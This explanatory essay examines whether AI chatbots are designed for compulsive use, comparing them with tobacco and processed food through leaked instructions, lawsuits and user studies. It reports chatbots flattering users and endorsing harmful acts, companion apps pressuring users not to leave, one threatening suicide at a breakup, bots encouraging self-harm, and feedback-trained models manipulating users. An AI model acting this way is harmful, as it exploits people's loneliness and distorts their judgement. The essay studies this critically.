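The Wall Street Journal obtained a December 2025 memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Mint reprinted the Journal's article as *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. The reporters took "user signals" to include one-click feedback, the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They also reported that relying on this feedback had greatly increased daily use. In a passage that Magzter carries, someone who had worked on the model called the increase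 "a 'wow' bump".

According to another passage that the blogger ziyunli quotes, early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on users' choices hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning. So users were apparently rewarding something other than ability in those subjects, which may have been flattery but could also have been clearer writing or a friendlier tone.

The most explicit documents come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. For *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained and verified the standing instructions for the companion characters in xAI's chatbot, Grok. Ani, an animated girlfriend, was instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for other companions called for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and for a fun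 question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

The phrase "wanting more" resembles the language of the 1985 Reynolds report on the ideal drink, though in a script for a romantic character it could be theatrical writing. The instruction to revive a flagging conversation is harder to explain as theatre. Two people also told the reporters that Musk had repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Their account is testimony rather than a document, but it fits the instructions. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

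In a published paper, Nie and colleagues, engineers at Meta, wrote that they set out to increase how regularly and how much people use the company's AI characters. The paper is more candid than any leaked memo from OpenAI. It treats engagement as a normal engineering target, and nothing in it suggests that the team wanted users to lose control.

The main claims about intent at Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, are still allegations. Kentucky alleges in a lawsuit that the company designed its products to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes an unredacted version of the complaint, which the state filed in October 2026. The complaint's examples include chatbots that insulted a user's appearance and encouraged self-harm,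 though it is unclear how the conversations came about. Such replies are stronger evidence of poor safeguards than of a plan to hold attention, since insults are unlikely to keep people using a product. Kentucky also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre about an abusive chatbot, but this bears on what the company knew rather than what it intended. Character.AI has said that it prioritises users' safety.

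Eight US states made similar allegations against OpenAI that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent findings.

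### What each source of revenue rewards

The way a company earns money affects which users it wants. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an hour of conversation costs the company 25 cents in computing. Its monthly result for one user would then be:

| Source of revenue | User who chats for 10 hours | User who chats for 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription of $20 | $17.50 profit | $5 loss |
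| Advertising worth 40 cents an hour | $1.50 profit | $15 profit |
| Usage fee of 50 cents an hour | $2.50 profit | $25 profit |

A company funded by advertising or usage fees makes money from every extra hour of use, as long as the revenue exceeds the computing costs. Under a flat subscription, the heaviest users cost more to serve but pay no more, so the company has a reason to keep conversations short.

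A company that sells chatbot subscriptions would rather customers used the chatbot less, but it still has a reason to keep them subscribed. If someone who chats for 10 hours a month cancels after two months, the company has made $35. Someone who chats for 60 hours a month brings in only $5 a month, but the company makes $60 if they stay for a year. The company can therefore profit from a chatbot that people feel unable to give up.

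OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT, sells flat monthly plans such as Plus and Pro, and charges outside developers usage fees to build on its models. It argues that its interests match its users', because people ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. That is probably true of many subscribers, but people who can't break a habit also renew. Altman's December memo paused plans for advertising so that staff could concentrate on improving the chatbot, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

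Meta's AI characters are in apps that depend on advertising, so its interest in longer use is easy to understand. xAI's reason for encouraging long conversations in its companions' instructions is less clear. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported that xAI launched the companions for paying SuperGrok subscribers, and a flat fee should have made the company wary of long conversations, which add computing costs but no revenue.

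Pressure from investors may explain this. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies are trying to show that their user bases are growing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, then $500 billion. A company that relies partly on investors' money can afford to lose some on heavy users if those users' enthusiasm helps it raise more. Subscriptions therefore protect less against engagement-seeking than the table suggests, at least while a company is growing fast.

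### Deliberate design or drift?

Critics who think the design was deliberate can point out that OpenAI's staff understood the danger early. In 2020 the company's researchers debated whether Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, should use OpenAI's technology, after many Replika users had fallen in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Five years later, OpenAI released the chatbot version that brought more people back each day, over the objections of the team responsible for the chatbot's tone. After the company had seen the consequences, its chief executive asked for better use of the same kind of signal.

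One argument that OpenAI drifted into making a flattering chatbot is that no one there seems to have asked for one. Its engineers added user ratings to the training because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The combined update did well in the company's routine tests, which did not measure sycophancy. The company's written rules forbade the resulting behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although test users had liked it, and later lost goodwill by releasing a less validating model. It also stopped working with Replika and has since added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company trying to make its chatbot compulsive would have had little reason to do any of this, except perhaps to protect its reputation.

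Drift is the better explanation of the April update, though OpenAI was careless in overruling its testers, but it is a poor explanation of what came later. By October 2025 the company knew that training on users' approval could produce sycophancy, and its study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused the outcomes, but it was a reason for caution. OpenAI still deliberately pursued more daily use, believing that new safeguards had dealt with the worst of the risk. It knowingly accepted a risk, but that does not mean it wanted people to become dependent.

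xAI's instructions are much harder to put down to drift, because somebody had to write them. They show an intention to hold people's attention by playing on their emotions, at least in the companion characters. They don't show that xAI studied how to make people dependent, or that it succeeded.

The best evidence of intent would be what a company did when its metrics and its users' welfare conflicted. If its files showed that it had repeatedly rejected versions that raised daily use, on the grounds that they made lonely users worse off, that would count strongly against deliberate design. Files showing that it had identified its most dependent users and tailored features to keep them would count strongly for it. Bonuses tied to time spent, instructions to the people who rate answers, and any research on why users fail to quit would also help. Conversations with the finished chatbot can't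 settle the question, because a flattering answer looks the same whether an engineer intended it or a reward signal produced it by accident.

Someone who stays up all night with a chatbot loses the same sleep whether its designers planned that or it was a side effect of the metric they chose. Intent matters more for the remedy. A company that didn't intend compulsive use may correct itself once it measures the right thing, as OpenAI tried to do with its tests for sycophancy, but a company that wants compulsive use will probably need outside pressure.

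Blame depends heavily on intent, but also on what a company knew. Most people would judge a designer who sets out to exploit loneliness more harshly than one who misreads a chart. But the second designer's excuse gets weaker with every warning, and a company that has already withdrawn one sycophantic model can't plausibly say that the next one surprised it.

A company's good intentions can also change when its owner does. Character.AI has restricted minors' access to some of its features, but by October 2026 it was in bankruptcy proceedings. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

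## What happens to people who use such chatbots?

A company can aim for compulsive use and fail, or cause it without trying, so only studies of users can show what chatbots do to them. Researchers have run several randomised trials, most lasting a month or less. These give good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people feel to it, but they have not shown that chatbots commonly make people dependent.

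### A trial that measured liking and wanting

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether a chatbot can create craving. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person one of five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

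All five versions were the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that made the model friendlier when added to its internal numbers and more formal when subtracted from them. They set the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by a number between −1 and 1. At the friendly end of this range, the chatbot joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

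Written instructions can produce a similar range of manners, but users can talk a chatbot out of following them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points as people tired of the warm versions and came to enjoy the cold ones more. They rated both about equally helpful throughout.

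Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. People with a warm version scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a parallel trial of 1,506 people who each had a single conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to that inclination a month later.

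Liking and wanting therefore diverged, as Robinson and Berridge argue they do in drug addiction, though the changes were small. Sadness is also a loose measure of wanting, since people can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Because the researchers paid participants to take part on a schedule, the trial could not show whether anyone would have opened the chatbot unprompted or struggled to stay away.

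The team tested behaviour once, at the end, when participants could either stop immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot. 44% chose to say goodbye. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But many people with the coldest version also said goodbye, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

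### More warmth is not always more appealing

People found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, when the dose multiplier was about 0.5. The full dose put some of them off. This pattern resembles Moskowitz's bliss point for sugar, except that attachment peaked as well as enjoyment.

Kirk and colleagues also used an AI grader to score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that newer models were warmer. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as their own model at a multiplier of 0.28. If the trend continues, commercial chatbots will move closer to the level of warmth at which people in the trial became most attached.

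Averages could hide a few people who reacted much more strongly, so the researchers also looked at individuals. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their liking fell over the month while their sadness at parting rose. Changes of any size counted, so the 23% would include a person whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12. It also includes people who talked to the cold versions.

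The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, one more in every 11 showed it than among people who discussed politics with a cold one.

Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to how much people liked it or felt attached to it. This is mildly reassuring, given how much existing models change their answers when they have a user's profile. But warmth could give a false impression of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher out of 100 for seeming to remember them than those with a cold version did.

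### What flattery does in a single conversation

Warmth and flattery are hard to separate. When Kirk's team tested its model for sycophancy, the score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though the test covered a slightly wider range of settings than the trial did. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore come from the model agreeing with users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied agreement directly. They first measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed something a user had done or was thinking of doing. The models did so 49% more often than people, by the paper's headline figure. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts:

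- On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The Reddit comparison makes people look stricter than they are, because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the author, which set the human rate of endorsement at zero. It is still striking that the models took the author's side half the time.

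Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

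People who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose chatbot had criticised them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had endorsed them.

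Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Those who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but it swayed them just as much.

Agreement made a significant difference to people's wish to return, but a friendlier, more human-like style did not. This strengthens the suspicion that agreement explains part of what Kirk's team found, although we can't tell from one written reply what a friendly manner does over a month.

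Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to return to the chatbot, straight after one encounter. They did not measure difficulty in stopping, despite the word "dependence" in the title, and Kirk's trial suggests that first impressions of an appealing chatbot fade. The comparison also lacked a neutral chatbot, so people may have been drawn to the flattering version or merely put off by the critical one.

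### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal prompts, impersonal prompts or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires also covered loneliness, time with other people and problematic use.

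The differences between the groups were tiny. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice finished 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. But the engaging voice also led people to use ChatGPT for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm or benefit from that extra time, so these results don't show the voice's overall effect.

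The finding that drew more attention was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, socialised less, and had more problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' scores at the start. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and someone whose relationship breaks up in the second week may well become lonelier and also talk to it more.

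Lonely people may also be more likely to start using chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a sample of chatbot users in which 90% were lonely, a far higher rate than in comparable groups of students.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours at a time. It suggests that dependence is unusual among ordinary users. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales that start at 1. People who had already used companion chatbots tended to finish with higher scores on both.

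*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for longer, but without random assignment. It surveyed 1,182 users and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. That fits the idea that chatbots displace friendships, but losing touch with friends could also lead someone to rely more on a chatbot. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the nearly two-thirds of users who did not answer the second survey, but it works only if its assumptions about those people are right.

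What people would otherwise be doing also matters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The trial was small, and a puzzle habit is probably less worrying than a habit of confiding in software, but the result is direct evidence against the assumption that AI companions are unusually habit-forming.

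### Evidence of benefit

Many people turn to chatbots for comfort, and in the short term they often get it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) draws on earlier research by De Freitas in which 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. That research found that companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because users feel heard.

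Longer trials have found smaller effects. In the MIT study, loneliness fell by 0.02 points on a four-point scale over the month. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain the decrease. Participants also socialised slightly less by the end.

Kirk's team asked participants about their mood immediately before and after each conversation. Warm versions of the chatbot left people feeling about 2.5 points better than cold ones on a 100-point scale, an advantage that shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but very small differences.

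Both groups talked to a chatbot, so that result shows that warmth added nothing lasting, but not whether talking to a chatbot helps. To examine that, the researchers compared the month-long participants with people who had only one conversation. People who discussed personal problems every day were no better off than the single-conversation group. Those who debated politics every day had better emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that would be hard to notice in everyday life. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

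The trial used a general-purpose chatbot, and the researchers caution that their results may not apply to chatbots trained for therapy. They also did not specifically recruit people who were isolated or in crisis, who might benefit more from a sympathetic conversation and be harmed more by a bad one.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

People often tell a companion chatbot that they are leaving, as they would tell a friend, which gives the chatbot a chance to make them stay. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond. In 200 conversations on each app, they had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye.

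In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% in PolyBuzz, 57% in Talkie, 31% in Replika, 27% in Character.AI and 14% in Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. A companion app can evidently let users leave without pressuring them, though the audit does not establish whether the other companies designed their replies to apply pressure or failed to prevent it.

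The researchers then tested replies from the audit on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to give up an app that used them.

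| Jessie's reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

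Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer. The paper's main finding is that such replies increase engagement by up to 14 times, but the absolute change was about three extra messages and 80 seconds. An extra minute or so matters more if it happens every night, but the experiment covered only one conversation.

Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to anger and, when Jessie hinted at something unsaid, to curiosity. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain them, although an unfamiliar chatbot may be a poor test of guilt. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one reassured Jessie that it had "been more than enough".

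A third experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed that a chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say raised people's curiosity but not their enjoyment. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This resembles wanting without liking, but it is probably more like a television cliffhanger than a craving, because the curiosity disappears once the person hears what the chatbot had to say.

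The table also shows why a company might keep the most effective tactic, the hint. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but unlike clinging and coercion, it did not make them want to quit the app.

The audit covered only very brief contact with chatbots. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers did not rely entirely on participants' memories.

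The companions coaxed people to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some began unwanted sexual exchanges. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide. Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", a type of dark pattern that exploits people's impulse to look after a relationship.

The pressure can extend beyond the conversation. In 2025, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared" (quoted in Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

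Sixteen interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached people who had already posted about their AI relationships, so someone who used a companion for a month, got bored and deleted it was unlikely to take part.

### People who say they are addicted

The most vivid accounts of losing control come from people who describe themselves as addicted. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities and identified three patterns. Some people could not stop writing themselves into stories, some were attached to a companion, and others kept asking questions long after they had meant to stop. In all three, the chatbot gave people exactly what they wanted for almost no effort. Users also described two standard signs of behavioural addiction, repeated relapses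 and conflict with the rest of their lives.

The researchers present this as evidence that chatbot addiction is a real and distinct condition. Critics say there is too little evidence that people's lives suffer. The Reddit posts are only a partial answer to that criticism, because the team searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and kept posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction. The symptoms in posts chosen this way were likely to match the addiction literature.

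*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions. Users reported slightly more benefits than harms (11,245 compared with 10,852). Companions acting as coaches had the strongest association with disruption to daily life, at 25%, although users also credited them with practical help. Those acting as romantic partners had a stronger association with changes in mood, at 38%.

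Agarwal and colleagues inferred signs of addiction from the text of the posts, and some of the signs are very broad. They counted using a companion to manage one's feelings as "mood modification", so a person who cheers up after a chat would show a sign of addiction, as would anyone who phones a friend after a bad day. They also took only popular posts from the largest community, r/CharacterAI, and dramatic stories may be more likely to become popular.

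Other reports come from people who already believe that a chatbot has harmed them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports and found delusions in 55%, loss of sleep in 16% and compulsive use in 13%. Compulsive use may therefore be a minor part of the harm from chatbots, though people describing a delusion might not think to mention how often they used the chatbot.

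Even the word "dependent" can mislead. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on several statements from addiction questionnaires, such as having difficulty controlling their use or losing sleep over it. Even among those who called themselves dependent, the typical answer to these two statements was the lowest on the scale. Some of them may have meant only that they rely on a chatbot for homework and emails, much as people depend on a car.

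None of these samples can show how common addiction is, because they leave out users who had no problem to post about. They also cannot establish that the chatbot was the cause, since a depressed person may both lose interest in other things and spend more time online. They do describe experiences that a trial of healthy volunteers using ChatGPT for five minutes a day would miss.

### How common is dependence?

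Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people develop a heightened emotional attachment to chatbots. The best available figure comes from OpenAI, which found possible signs of it in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At 0.15%, that is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

The figure could be too high or too low as a measure of dependence. Someone can be fond of a chatbot without being harmed by it or finding it hard to stop using it, while a person who compulsively checks ChatGPT for reassurance about their health may never express affection for it. The count also covers a single week, so more people would show such signs at some point in a year. It applies to a general assistant, and attachment is probably more common on apps that offer a girlfriend or best friend.

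Using chatbots for companionship is much more common. In Kirk's sample of British adults, which matched the census for age, gender and race, 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship. Cheng's team cites a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious.

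Many people also stop using chatbots. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions* (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots altogether within roughly a year. The survey did not establish how hard it was for them to quit, and the people who never replied could include some who had lost interest and others who were using Character.AI more than ever.

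## Where does the comparison with tobacco and food hold, and where does it fail?

Nobody knows how often chatbots make people dependent, so dependence can't be the basis for comparing them with cigarettes and processed food. The comparison may still be useful if chatbots influence people through similar mechanisms, or if their makers profit from similar features. One way to check is to see whether chatbots fit the five parallels that Gearhardt and colleagues draw between cigarettes and processed food.

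In the table, a similar mechanism means that a feature affects users in the same way, and a similar incentive means that companies gain from it for the same reason. Where neither is similar, the comparison rests only on a shared word.

| Feature | Cigarettes and processed food | Closest counterpart in a chatbot | Kind of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Nicotine at 1–2% of a cigarette's weight; concentrated starch, sugar and fat | How warm or flattering the answers are | Mostly words |
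| Speed of delivery | Nicotine that reaches the brain in seconds; food that digests quickly | An answer within seconds | Mechanism, in part |
| Sensory engineering | Menthol; flavours that fade fast | Praise, intimacy, follow-up questions | Incentive |
| Ubiquity | Lighters, vending machines, delivery apps | A phone that is always at hand | Mechanism |
| Deceptive reformulation | Filters, "light" cigarettes, low-fat snacks | Some "less sycophantic" or "teen-safe" versions | Incentive |

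### The features one at a time

Dose is the weakest parallel between chatbots and tobacco. A smoker's body absorbs nicotine, clears it and then lacks it, which prompts the next cigarette. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's warmth wears off in this way and prompts the user to return. Kirk and colleagues used the word "dose" for the strength of their chatbot's warmth, and people became most attached at a middling setting. Smokers also prefer a middling amount of nicotine, but people have the same preference for salt in soup and small talk from a hairdresser, so the shared pattern doesn't show that warmth acts like nicotine.

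Speed is a better parallel. A reward, whether a drug or a kind word, generally reinforces an action more strongly when it follows quickly. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that lists the immediate appearance of answers among the features that may encourage addictive use. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) likewise treats effortless design as a possible harm, because it makes impulsive use easier. But speed also has a pharmacological effect with nicotine that it doesn't have with chatbots, since a faster rise in the drug produces a steeper rise in dopamine. Quick answers are also much of what makes a chatbot useful at work.

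A chatbot's manner can make each use more pleasant and encourage another. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues drew on interviews, test conversations and the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. They found that ChatGPT and Claude often praise a request, answer it and then offer something further, such as more ways to cook potatoes. Flavour designers who make a taste fade quickly also want one bite to lead to another, so the incentive is similar wherever a company earns more from more use. The psychology is different, because a fading taste leaves the eater wanting it back, while a follow-up offer relies on curiosity or politeness and may simply be good service.

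More troublingly, one user quoted by Hiniker and colleagues said that arguments with a companion chatbot soon used up the free messages, and the user then had to pay to continue. A company could profit from such arguments, but this account doesn't show that anyone designed the chatbot to start them.

Constant availability works in much the same way for tobacco, food and chatbots. A cue provokes more craving when people can act on it, and someone who feels lonely at three in the morning can open an app when they can't ring a friend. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that about 16% of adults use AI companions. But email, games and the news are also always available on a phone, so availability doesn't make chatbots any more like cigarettes than other apps are.

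### Designing by the customer's first reaction

The strongest similarity, which is broader than any of the five, is that food companies and chatbot developers both use people's immediate reactions to shape their products. A food company tests recipes on a panel and keeps the ones people choose, and a developer trains a chatbot on ratings or releases the version that wins an A/B test. This can make either product more compelling without anyone specifying how or knowing why.

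The chatbots that learned to manipulate a small minority of simulated users are the clearest example. Williams and colleagues add in their ethics statement that the best-known cases of real chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms then publicly known to optimise for user feedback. The researchers think such training could explain the chatbots' behaviour. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the training was the cause, because other companies may have used the same methods without saying so.

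One objection to the comparison is that most good products, including bread, are also refined in response to customers' reactions, so this alone is not enough to condemn a product. In *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, Oosterlinck and Segers (2026) ask whether even ultra-processed food is a new category or an intensified form of something very old, since people have long milled, fermented and cooked food to make it tastier and easier to digest.

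Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offer the best answer to this objection in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), though they were writing about social media. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest more of what they enjoy, or making things worse for someone who hoped the bowl would go away. Refilling a bowl of salad is probably safe.

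Their model divides a person into an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and treats the second side's wishes as what the person really wants. After each item, such as a video, there is a probability p that impulse carries the person straight to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability q that it still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Impulse then adds p/(1 − p) unwanted ones. If a wanted item is worth v, an unwanted item is worth nothing, and the time spent on any item costs W, the average benefit of a visit is:

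v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 2 and W is 1:

| Version of the product | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More useful (p = 0.5) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Harder to leave (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still (p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

People consume 19 items of each version, so a test that counts items can't distinguish the more useful version from the one that is harder to leave. In the last row, a person who can foresee the loss stops visiting. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until users suddenly quit, which may be why some of the heaviest users of social media delete their accounts.

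In the model, a platform can go wrong even when the company running it is trying to make users happy, because the company takes use as proof of enjoyment. Refining a product based on people's reactions is therefore fine where impulse and considered judgement agree, as they mostly do when a carpenter picks a hammer, but risky where they differ. They can differ with chatbots, since people in the *Science* experiments preferred answers that left them less willing to make amends. However, the model fits a video feed better than a chatbot, because a chatbot usually waits for the user to type something.

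Users can try to correct the product themselves, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who benefits from calm music at work but listens for longer when the platform plays a favourite artist. To get calm music recommended, the listener has to cut down on the favourite artist enough to outweigh those longer sessions.

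### What is different about chatbots

Cigarettes would be dangerous even if nobody craved them, because the smoke causes disease. Smoking kills about 490,000 Americans a year, according to Milbank Quarterly's *The Engineering and Regulation of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026). People don't ingest anything when they use a chatbot, and researchers have not established a pathway from use to disease. An hour of conversation therefore can't be counted as harm the way a pack of cigarettes can. Critics have to show that the conversation led to harm, such as a bad decision, or displaced something valuable, such as a friendship or a night's sleep.

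Chatbots also have large practical benefits. People use them to write code, translate letters and understand a diagnosis, and Shen and colleagues cite a study in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater well-being. Companionship from a chatbot can also meet a real need. In *Social Snacks*, Ye (2026) reports interviews with people who turned to chatbots because therapy was too expensive or they needed support in the middle of the night. Ye argues that for many of them, the alternative is isolation.

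Discouraging all chatbot use, as governments do with smoking, would therefore mean giving up large benefits. Food is the better guide here because people have to eat, and Gearhardt and colleagues want regulators to prioritize the riskiest products. With chatbots, that would mean focusing on particular features or on companion apps, which the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes as designed for attachment and not just engagement.

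A chatbot can adapt to each user, whereas Lunchables of the same kind were identical for every child. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that older dark patterns, such as countdown timers, are fixed, while a language model can generate manipulation in real time and tailor it to the person. The user also changes the chatbot's behaviour during a conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes feedback loops in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce a harmful belief.

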